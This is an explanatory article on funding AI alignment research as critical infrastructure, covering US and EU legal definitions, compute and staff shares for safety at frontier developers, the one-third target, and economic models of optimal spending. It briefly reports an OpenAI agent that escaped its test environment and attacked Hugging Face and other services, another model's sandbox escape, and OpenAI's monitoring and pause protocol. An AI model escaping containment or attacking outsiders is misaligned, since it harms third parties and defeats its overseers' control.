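# Funding AI alignment research as critical infrastructure: who pays, how much, and how the spending is checked

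## What does it mean to treat alignment research as critical infrastructure?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. AI companies, universities, philanthropic foundations and governments each pay for some of it, largely at their own discretion. Some researchers and policy writers want societies to fund it more like power grids and water systems, with money that arrives every year, increases as AI products become more dangerous, and is recorded in accounts that outsiders can inspect. This is roughly what calling alignment research "critical infrastructure" means. The phrase is also a legal term, and in the United States its legal consequences have little to do with research budgets.

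### The basic terms

The UK government describes alignment as developing systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours" in its grant notice for *The Alignment Project*, which funds alignment research. For example, a researcher might train a model to report honestly on its own work and then build a test that detects false reports. Safety research is a wider category that includes alignment research, work on misuse (such as a criminal using a model to write malware), tests for dangerous capabilities, and oversight of AI systems. Capability research is research and training meant to make AI systems better at, for instance, writing software or finishing longer tasks.

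These categories overlap, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Writers also define them differently. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) uses "alignment research" for basically anything that increases society's control over powerful AI, including defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). That is close to what others call safety research, so two estimates of "alignment spending" can differ simply because they use different definitions.

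A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. It needs compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI models, which engineers usually measure in chip-hours. The developer trains a model by passing large amounts of text and other data through a network of numerical parameters and adjusting the parameters until the outputs improve. It serves customers by running the finished model on their requests. Its safety researchers run the same model on test cases and record what happens inside it, or they train altered copies to see how a fault arises and whether a fix removes it. All of these jobs consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which the chips in an AI data center do well, so the same chip can process customer requests in the afternoon and run a safety experiment at night. Chips are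 not fully interchangeable, because the largest training runs need thousands of them in one tightly connected cluster, while customer requests can go to smaller or older clusters.

Safety research competes with products for the same machines. Demand for AI compute currently exceeds supply, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), so a chip-hour used for a safety experiment is usually one that someone else wanted. This competition matters because money alone does not buy every kind of alignment research. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, some of the work depends on access to frontier models and significant compute, and independent researchers often find it difficult to do. OpenAI has an interest in that claim, which puts developers at the centre of the field, but the technical point is sound because researchers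 cannot study the inner workings of a model they cannot run.

### What the law calls critical infrastructure

Congress defined critical infrastructure in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. Under section 5195c of title 42 of the U.S. Code, the term covers physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating impact on security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

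The European Union's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities defines infrastructure as critical if it is necessary for providing an essential service, meaning one that is crucial for vital societal functions, economic activities, public health and safety, or the environment.

The United States applies the definition mainly by sector. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates voluntary partnerships between government and business across 16 designated sectors, and officials judge an asset critical by the predicted consequences of losing it. They have not always applied this test strictly. The Department of Homeland Security's national database of critical assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. A narrower priority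 list held 1,404 assets in May 2021.

AI is not among the 16 sectors. The SC Media column *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* states that the US government has made no such designation, and Boguslaw's (2026) *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, published on November 20, reports that industry groups were still lobbying for one. If AI as a whole lacks the status, so does alignment research. No government elsewhere appears to have singled out alignment research either.

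The nearest thing to it is a proposal. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), an advocacy group asked the President to create an AI sector and listed "evaluation and alignment systems" among its contents, next to model weights, data centers and chips. The group relied on CISA's framework for new sectors, which has four conditions:

- the candidate is a coherent collection of assets with a common function;
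- its disruption would be debilitating;
- existing rules do not manage its risks;
- it would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

The bar is real. CISA proposed evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy under this framework, and in 2024 the President designated neither.

Alignment research on its own would score well on the gap in existing rules but poorly on disruption. If every alignment researcher stopped work tomorrow, no service would fail that day. The harm would come later and be less visible, as developers released systems that nobody knew how to check. A statute about the "incapacity or destruction" of things that already work is poorly suited to that kind of loss. CISA's approach is also becoming less suitable for a research field. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* quotes the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, on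 a shift from broad sectors towards the specific assets that adversaries are most likely to target.

Designation would also bring the wrong benefits for alignment research. Two former homeland security officials told CyberScoop that they expect frontier models or the companies behind them to gain the status eventually. The benefits listed in its article, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, are incident response, cybersecurity software and real-time threat intelligence, often free of charge. These protect AI systems from attackers, but they do little about a system whose own behaviour is the problem, and they don't pay for alignment research. Americans for Responsible Innovation requested research money separately, asking Congress to fund grants for AI infrastructure safety and security through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's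 research funder.

The legal label also has opponents. Boguslaw reports, citing unnamed sources, that designation would largely serve to increase surveillance of individual critics of AI, because AI companies and federal law enforcement would share more information on US citizens. Whether or not that forecast is right, campaigners for better-funded alignment research have some reason to avoid the statute. They also don't need it, because calling alignment research "critical infrastructure" is an argument by analogy.

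### What the analogy claims

Part of the claim is that many people depend on the research. There is fair and growing evidence that people depend on AI itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 Ernst & Young survey in which 64 percent of US federal employees reported using AI applications daily or several times a week, though using a writing aid often is not the same as depending on it the way a hospital depends on electricity. A stronger consideration is that a handful of companies build the models on which other products run, so one flaw can spread widely. In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into an Amazon coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error kept them from running. That was a security failure, not an alignment failure, but a misaligned model would reach its users through the same channels. The public therefore depends on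 alignment research indirectly, because people rely on AI systems and the research is what would justify that reliance.

The analogy also rests on harm to outsiders who had no part in the decision that caused it, which economists call an externality. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. SC Media's columnist says the agent took 17,600 actions over about four and a half days and broke into accounts on four other public services. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, yet it bore some of the harm. A developer that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on preventing such events.

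Another claim is that a market supplies too little alignment research because published results are much like public goods. A public good, such as a street lamp, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and its supplier cannot easily exclude those who do not pay. If a university team publishes a reliable test for models that hide their mistakes, every developer can run it, including those that contributed nothing, so each has a reason to let somebody else pay for the research.

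The market is likely to undersupply some alignment research, but not all of it. A company can keep a method secret, and customers will pay for an assistant that does as they ask, so the market funds work that improves the product. Undersupply is most likely where the benefit goes to rivals, bystanders or users of systems that do not exist yet. OpenAI similarly concedes that progress needs sustained investment in independent, exploratory research, and that large laboratories have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry. Economic theory gives a reason to expect a shortfall, but neither the theory nor OpenAI's statement shows how large it is.

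The two market failures also imply different payers. If the problem is that research is a public good, the ordinary remedy is to fund it through taxes. The remedy for an externality is to charge whoever creates the risk. A court could do that by making developers compensate their victims, but this would not fund any research. People who use the infrastructure analogy often want both taxpayers and developers to pay, and they need a separate argument for each.

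### What would follow in practice

If governments treated alignment research as critical infrastructure, they would have to fund it for longer. A team that hires doctoral students or maintains a set of tests needs to know whether it can pay salaries in three years' time, and water companies and grid operators plan their upkeep over far longer periods than that. The Alignment Project shows how far present practice is from this. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies serious AI risks, launched the fund in 2025, and its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. UK AISI then told applicants that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

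Payment would also become compulsory. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, about £5.6 million, or roughly a fifth of the £27 million. That contribution was voluntary, and OpenAI is free to give nothing next time. A duty to pay could take the form of a levy, a compulsory charge on companies earmarked for a stated purpose. Some other industries already pay into funds of this kind. The duty could instead require each developer to maintain a minimum safety share, the part of a stated total (research money, research compute or staff) that goes to safety research. Some researchers have proposed one-third of AI research and development budgets. Fox's Global Alignment Fund would draw on government money, at least initially.

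Lastly, whoever spent the money would account for it publicly. Grant-makers already require reports for their own use. UK AISI, for example, pays its grantees monthly in arrears, and only if they report on agreed milestones. Developers have no similar requirement for their internal spending, which is where the compute is. The equivalent for them would be a compute disclosure, a published account of how a company divides its compute among uses.

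Designation as critical infrastructure in the United States would deliver none of these changes, and it tends to favor confidentiality over openness. The partnerships that the Congressional Research Service describes were built around confidential discussions between companies and officials, and the owners of vulnerable systems may have to pay to secure them. Advocates of the analogy have in mind something closer to a regulated utility, where a public commission reviews spending on upkeep and can inspect the books, and customers cover that spending through their bills.

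### Where the analogy is weak

Alignment research differs from infrastructure such as a power grid because there is no assurance that enough spending will produce the intended result. Engineers know how to generate and carry electricity, so a utility that spends enough on maintenance can expect the lights to stay on. By contrast, UK AISI considers today's methods for training and controlling AI systems "likely insufficient" for future ones, and OpenAI writes that the field does not yet know which approaches will prove most durable. Fox goes further and allows that the problem may be unsolvable, at least for AI more capable than people. He argues that a serious attempt would still be worth the money, since policymakers would need to know if it had failed. That is a good reason to fund research but an odd reason to build infrastructure, which people normally build to provide a service they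 already know is possible.

Steady spending on a utility is adequate evidence that the service works. But a developer could make every payment for alignment research on time and still release a model that no one knows how to control. A government that was reassured by these payments would be worse off than one that had never compared alignment research to infrastructure.

The comparison to critical infrastructure fits some alignment work better than the rest. Testing each new model before release, watching deployed models for signs of misbehaviour and keeping test sets up to date are recurring tasks with countable outputs, like inspecting bridges. Finding a method that will keep a much more capable system to its users' intentions is basic research, with a long and uncertain return. A single budget line for "alignment" would cover both, though the recurring tasks need dependable funding for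 their running costs and the basic research needs many independent attempts, most of which will probably fail.

Nobody can yet calculate how much funding for alignment research is enough. Grid planners calculate the reserve capacity they need by forecasting peak demand and deciding how often they will tolerate a shortage. Alignment research has no agreed measure of demand, no accepted failure rate and no known relation between money spent and risk removed. A government can still choose a figure based on how bad the risk looks or how much the field can spend on good work.

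## How much is spent on AI safety research now?

Measurements published in 2026 cover only part of what developers, foundations and governments spend on AI safety research. In one week of July, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development (R&D) went to safety work. An outside count at four leading developers identified about 3% of all employees as safety staff. Anthropic's safety compute cost around $0.4 billion in the first half of the year, according to a rough calculation from its accounts. These figures measure different things, so they cannot be meaningfully added or averaged.

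### Computing power

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on September 17, 2026, covers how the company allocated compute in the week of July 13 to 20. About 6% of its AI R&D compute went to safety work that week, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), which gives alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluation tests as examples.

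The total here is R&D compute, which excludes compute used to answer customers' requests. Safety work is therefore a smaller share of all the compute Anthropic uses.

The safety share was higher within R&D driven by AI agents, where about 12% of the compute went to safety projects. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Infobae all describe the figure this way.

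If agent-driven work is a subset of all R&D, taking a fraction *a* of R&D compute, and safety takes a share *s* of the remaining compute, then 0.12*a* + *s*(1 − *a*) = 0.06. Since *s* cannot be negative, *a* cannot be much more than one half. If *a* were one quarter, safety would take 4% of the remaining compute. Safety's share may be lower there because large training runs use most of that compute, but the percentages alone cannot confirm this. Anthropic's better-known finding that its model Claude "leads" 26% of R&D work cannot be used as *a*, because it is a share of tasks in August, not of compute in July.

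Some press reports changed the meaning of the 12%. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven R&D made up about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute, which would be a measure of automation, not safety work. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring". That wording refers to all compute instead of R&D compute, and to monitoring of running systems instead of safety research. Anthropic also screens its agents' actions before they take effect, but it reports on that separately.

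One week is a small sample, and the safety share can change a lot even when safety work doesn't. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of R&D compute a week, including 6 for safety and 40 for one large training run. If it postpones the run and leaves those chips idle, the safety share rises from 6% to 10%. According to its share prospectus, Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. Anthropic also expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate on slowing frontier development. A yearly average would be much more informative than a week in July, and Anthropic says it will publish the measurements regularly.

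Even an accurate yearly share of compute would be an imperfect measure of safety effort. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share does not directly represent the company's overall investment in safety. For example, a researcher might spend a month designing a test for dishonest answers and then run it in an afternoon on a few chips. Anthropic also calls its figures conservative, because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Both points suggest that 6% understates the effort, but they come from Anthropic, which measured the share itself. The company plans to have independent evaluators working inside it monitor metrics like these.

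OpenAI appears to be shifting resources towards safety, but the size of the shift is less clear. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test models. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "We've shifted a lot of compute". This is hard to compare with Anthropic's 6% because it describes a change rather than a level. A company that moves five percentage points of its R&D compute into safety could end up at 6% or 25%, depending on where it started. A comparison would also require the total, the period, and whether the compute went to research or to running safeguards.

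OpenAI made an even broader statement earlier, in February 2026, when its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that long-term, foundational research accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). He was rejecting claims by ten current and former employees that OpenAI was moving resources from experimental work to ChatGPT. Chen's definition of foundational research includes OpenAI's effort to build an automated researcher, much of which is capability research, so his statement is compatible with almost any safety share. The same article says OpenAI's researchers must apply to top executives for computing "credits" before they can start a project. If the company keeps records of those decisions, it should be able to calculate its safety share.

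OpenAI has also disclosed that its safety monitoring uses about 20% extra compute, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. In August it extended the requirement to all other tool use by its newer Astra model. When the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

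If the 20% is an overhead on the covered activity, a job that needs 100 chip-hours now takes about 120, and monitoring accounts for a sixth of the larger total. Monitoring would be a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute, since the rule does not cover everything. It is also an operating cost. It protects against the agents that OpenAI runs today and may produce useful records of misbehaviour, but it does not directly fund research into better training methods. This 20% is unrelated to the 20% of compute that OpenAI pledged to alignment research in 2023.

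Two other sets of percentages are hypothetical and are not evidence about any real company. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example of a compute disclosure in which capability R&D takes 64% of a company's compute, other R&D 4%, serving customers 19% and safeguard classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) 4%, with 7% idle. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models a developer that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

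These figures show how much the percentage depends on whether it is a share of all compute or only of research compute. Gan's 5% of all compute is 9% of research compute. Larsen and Dean's 4% of all compute is just under 6% of R&D compute. That is close to Anthropic's figure, but their example is made up, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic's figure is right.

### Staff

The most systematic recent count of AI safety staff comes from Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. A Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked the firm to investigate after the developers declined to provide staff numbers, and published the result in March 2026. According to the column in Mint, Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies had an estimated total of more than 11,000 employees, so at most about 3.4%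 of them worked full time on safety.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work. It included work on aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure, and preventing them from triggering psychosis in users. This category is wider than alignment research and probably includes some work that isn't research. For example, the count could include an engineer who maintains a filter for harmful requests.

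The method could undercount or overcount safety staff. It will miss people who have no public profile or whose profile does not mention safety, and the columnist accepts that it probably missed some relevant staff at each company. But Glass.ai gave the companies the benefit of the doubt by considering people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. Many bug bounty participants are not employees, so any of these whom Glass.ai counted would be in the 373 but not in the 11,000.

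OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but again declined to supply their own. xAI did not respond. Anthropic's objection was the most specific. Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff there, nearly a third of the total for the four companies. Anthropic replied that this "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, and said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams.

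The objection is plausible, because a search for job titles will undercount safety work where it is everyone's job. But the true number is then impossible to check, since a company can describe almost any engineer as contributing to safety. Without an alternative figure, the objection deserves some weight, but not enough to set the count aside. If Glass.ai had missed half of the relevant people, the share would still be below 7%. It would have to have missed about two-thirds of them for the share to reach 10%.

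The staff share is not comparable with Anthropic's 6% of compute, because Glass.ai counts the whole workforce, including sales staff, lawyers and recruiters, while Anthropic counts only R&D. If half of the 11,000 employees worked in R&D (an assumption for illustration), the same 373 people would be nearly 7% of R&D staff. Safety's share of researchers should also be larger than its share of compute if safety research does need fewer chips.

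Headcount is a poor measure of results. The columnist mentions that a core team of roughly a dozen, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding. Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of how much work is done. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and a census of LinkedIn profiles cannot include them. A company could expand its safety research considerably by running more agents, without hiring anyone.

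### Money

Anthropic reported $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure expenses for the first six months of 2026, according to The Indian Express (2026). The figure comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The reported accounts do not separate out safety, so a dollar estimate of safety spending has to combine that total with percentages from other sources.

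The missing step is the part of the bill that paid for R&D. Gan writes that one frontier lab's 2026 accounts put at least 73% of its compute spending outside paying customers. The lab is probably Anthropic, since Gan draws on that company's 2026 filing for other facts about compute. Taking the 73% as R&D and applying the 6% from July gives:

$8.95 billion × 0.73 × 0.06 ≈ $0.39 billion

That is about 4.4% of Anthropic's compute bill and 2.4% of its $16.3 billion revenue in the same six months. Each step in this estimate relies on an assumption that could easily be wrong.

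- The 73% describes Anthropic and applies to the first half of 2026. If Gan had another company or period in mind, the calculation mixes two sets of books.
- All compute that did not serve paying customers went to AI R&D. Anthropic says that it directs its compute among research, model development, customers and internal use, and internal use need not be R&D. People who use Claude for free may be in the 73% as well. Both would make the estimate too high, though Gan's "at least" means that the starting percentage could also be too low.
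- The safety share from one week in July held from January to June. The sample week lies outside the period of the accounts, so this is an extrapolation backwards.
- A unit of safety compute costs as much as any other. Safety experiments that run on older chips or in smaller clusters would cost less than their share of compute suggests. The $8.95 billion also covers infrastructure, and the cost of that may not follow compute use closely.

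The table shows how the result changes with the R&D share and the safety share.

| R&D share of compute cost | Safety share of R&D compute | Safety compute, January–June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 73% | 6% | $0.39 billion |
| 50% | 6% | $0.27 billion |
| 73% | 3% | $0.20 billion |
| 50% | 3% | $0.13 billion |
| 73% | 12% | $0.78 billion |

The alternative values are guesses, since Anthropic has published no error range, but they show why $0.39 billion is reliable only as an order of magnitude. It is reasonable to think that Anthropic spent hundreds of millions of dollars on safety compute in those six months. Salaries and any grants to outside researchers would be additional.

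Doubling the result to get an annual figure would be unwise because the bill is growing so quickly. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses nearly quadrupled in a year, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025. If the safety share had stayed at 6% and R&D's share of the bill had not changed, spending on safety compute would also have nearly quadrupled. If safety spending had only doubled, Anthropic could have reported a large increase in dollars even though the share fell by almost half.

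The estimate also doesn't extend to the rest of the industry. Anthropic presents itself as putting safety first, so multiplying its share by its competitors' compute bills would probably give too high a total. The staff count offers some support for this, since Anthropic had 119 of the 373 people Glass.ai found, though part of the difference may come from how each company words its job titles.

Funding from outside the companies is much smaller. The first round of the UK government's Alignment Project came to about $36 million, at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution. The central estimate of Anthropic's spending on safety compute for half a year is nearly eleven times that, and the lowest estimate in the table is more than three times that. The average UK grant was around £450,000, which could pay for a small team but would cover little of the cost of an experiment that needs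 a large cluster of chips.

This comparison covers only one fund and one company, but other governments and foundations also pay for safety research. Adding up the figures takes care. A total that combined company spending with public programmes would count OpenAI's $7.5 million twice, because that money is part of the UK fund. A grant may also pay for several years of work, including salaries, while the Anthropic estimate covers only six months of compute.

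Still, the difference in scale is large enough to matter when deciding whom to pressure. On the central assumptions, moving one more percentage point of Anthropic's R&D compute into safety would be worth about $65 million over six months, nearly twice the first round of the UK fund.

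## Should safety spending rise with the risk of the product?

Safety spending should rise as AI products become more dangerous, but probably by less than the danger does. A group of prominent scientists proposed the best-known target, one-third of AI R&D budgets, in 2023, based on judgement rather than calculation. Economic models can produce a figure, but it depends heavily on how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody has measured.

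### Reasons for linking spending to risk

One argument, based on the externality problem, is that whoever creates a risk should pay to reduce it. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) compares AI companies to manufacturers that release waste into rivers to cut costs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. If developers had to pay for the harm their models are expected to cause, a model twice as dangerous would cost them twice as much.

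AI developers differ from ordinary polluters because a global catastrophe would hurt them too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe harms all competitors equally. This exposure gives developers a selfish reason to invest in safety, but a weak one, since each would bear only a small part of a worldwide loss.

Competition weakens that reason further. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, told Gilson (2026) that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's self-interested choice leaves everyone worse off. Each laboratory expects its rivals to carry on even if it slows down, so it may as well race, particularly if it believes that it is safer than they are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites earlier models that support this. Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 how the value of arriving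 first can weaken safety incentives, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found in 2026 that dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) argues that Boeing made unsafe design choices in its 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

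Competition does not always have this effect. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-maximizing firms choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises over time. Two evenly matched firms may both pause without government intervention if their models are only slightly beyond the threshold. They are more likely to pause when the hazard is high. Faster safety progress also makes restraint more likely, but under one of the paper's assumptions about the hazard, both firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

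Customers can also push developers to spend more on safety. A business that builds on an AI model bears some of the cost when the model misbehaves, so it will pay more for a safer one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that competition among such businesses generally raises the developer's investment in safety. But the paper leaves out catastrophic risk, where the case for compulsory funding is strongest.

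Another argument is that a fixed annual sum would cover less of the problem each year as AI improves. More capable systems are better at exploiting weaknesses in oversight and testing, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and they can do more damage when they fail.

Spending that only matched today's risk would also come late. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety occur early in development. Gan also favors early spending, because safety knowledge reduces every later hazard. If spending is to rise with risk, it should be based on the risk that developers expect from their next models.

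### Where the figure of one-third comes from

In October 2023, a week before an international summit on AI safety in the UK, Bengio, Hinton and 22 other experts published a paper asking large technology companies and public funding bodies to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on "ensuring safety and ethical use". *Science* published a revised version in 2024 that kept the request.

The researchers gave several reasons for spending much more. They listed six unsolved problems, including AI systems that produce false but convincing output, behave unpredictably in new situations, or are too opaque to understand. They argued that making AI more capable was unlikely to solve some of them. They also thought AI might outperform people in many critical areas within that decade or the next, so the research could not wait.

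None of these reasons explains why the share should be one-third rather than one-tenth or one-half. The researchers did not estimate how much it would cost to solve the problems or how much the money would reduce the risk. Their only benchmark was that safety funding should be "comparable" to funding for AI capabilities. If a company gave one-third of its R&D budget to safety and the rest to capability research, capability research would still get twice as much. The two would be equal only if the company spent the remaining third on something else. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which the researchers cite beside the demand, sets out problems to study but does not estimate the cost of solving them.

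A second group made almost the same demand a week later, after a meeting at Ditchley Park near Oxford. In a statement that appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the group asked leading developers to commit at least one-third of their AI R&D to safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety and governance research in at least the same proportion. Six people, including Bengio, signed both documents, so the second is not independent support for the number. The Ditchley statement also refers only to "AI safety", while the earlier paper includes "ethical use", so a company might be able to count work on biased hiring software towards the earlier paper's target but not the Ditchley one.

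VentureBeat reported that Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, thought current risks did not need such measures. According to Insurance Journal, some companies objected to calls for AI regulation because of compliance costs and liability. We can't tell from either objection whether one-third is the wrong share.

Rough assumptions put Anthropic's safety compute at $0.39 billion for the first half of 2026. On the same assumptions, meeting the target of one-third of R&D compute would have cost about $2.2 billion. A fixed share has the practical advantage of rising automatically as developers spend more on R&D, but it depends on the size of the budget rather than the risk of the product. A company that spent its AI budget on translation software would have to spend the same share on safety as one that trained agents to break into computer networks.

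### Jones's estimate

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates the right amount for society as a whole. Jones starts from the value US agencies place on a statistical life, around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger would arrive within two decades, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, as long as the spending removed all the risk.

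The full model compares what people give up now with their chance of surviving to enjoy the future. Society spends a share of its income, *x*, during a period of danger, and a catastrophe either happens or does not happen at the end. The probability of extinction is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · exp(−α*x*)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. Jones's baseline inputs are:

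- a 1% risk of extinction, arriving in ten years;
- half of that risk can be removed, even with unlimited money;
- one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk;
- the rest of an average American's life is worth 180 years of average consumption;
- future generations count for nothing.

With these inputs, Jones finds that the best spending is 15.8% of GDP every year. He then changes one input at a time.

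| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---:|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

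The best level of spending rises with risk here, but not in proportion. Four times the risk (2% instead of 0.5%) justifies 2.8 times the spending. The best level is highest when spending is moderately effective, because if money achieves little, it is better to keep most of it, and if it achieves a lot, a smaller amount is enough.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, and it was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending barely reduced it. Jones told Gilson that spending should be at least 1% of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Fox estimated in 2025 that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment research.

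The percentages in Jones's March 2025 draft are probably too high, because the calculation appears to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. In the baseline, spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. But 15.8% of GDP is about $13,400 per person each year, or $134,000 over ten years, about four times the benefit.

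If the same equation includes all ten years of cost, the first dollar spent in the baseline returns only about 40 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. But if the existential risk is 5%, the first dollar returns about $2.10 and the best spending is around 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of that risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His case for very large spending can therefore still hold after this correction, but only for people who think the risk is well above his cautious 1% or that spending works better than he assumes. In the abstract of his published chapter, Jones still says that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of GDP.

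Jones's figures cover spending on anything that reduces the risk, so they aren't a budget for alignment research alone. That field now spends hundreds of millions of dollars and could not quickly make good use of hundreds of billions.

### Does twice the risk justify twice the spending?

Economists have studied a similar question about computer security. The 2002 Gordon–Loeb model calculates how much a company should spend to protect a set of data. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) explains that the company starts with an expected loss, the probability of a breach multiplied by the damage it would do. Each extra dollar of protection lowers that probability by less than the dollar before. The company should stop spending when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

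Gordon and Loeb found that the best spending never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss for the two kinds of protection they studied. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), Baryshnikov and Lelarge later showed separately that the limit holds for any protection whose breach probability is "log-convex" in spending, meaning each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Jones's formula has this property, yet his baseline spending over ten years totals 158% of one year's GDP, while the whole expected loss is only about 120%. This is another sign that the draft undercounts the cost.

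The best amount to spend on protection can fall as risk rises. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) gives a formula for the best investment under one of Gordon and Loeb's two kinds of protection. If a breach would cost $100 million and the effectiveness parameter is 1 per $1 million, the company should spend about $5 million when the chance of a breach is 50% and about $21 million when it is 90%. At 99% it should spend nothing, because this kind of protection does very little for data almost certain to be breached.

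A simpler calculation shows how this could work for an AI product. Suppose that a product has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*, and that spending *z* on safety cuts the expected loss from *pL* to *pL* · exp(−*z*/*k*). The constant *k* measures how hard the risk is to reduce, since spending an amount equal to *k* removes 63% of the expected loss. The total cost to society is

*pL* · exp(−*z*/*k*) + *z*

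which is lowest when *z* = *k* · ln(*pL*/*k*). If *pL* is smaller than *k*, the best spending is zero. The table uses a loss of $1 trillion and a *k* of $1 billion, both chosen for illustration.

| Probability of the loss | Expected loss without spending | Best safety spending | Spending as a share of expected loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $0 | 0% |
| 0.2% | $2 billion | $0.7 billion | 35% |
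| 0.5% | $5 billion | $1.6 billion | 32% |
| 1% | $10 billion | $2.3 billion | 23% |
| 2% | $20 billion | $3.0 billion | 15% |
| 10% | $100 billion | $4.6 billion | 5% |

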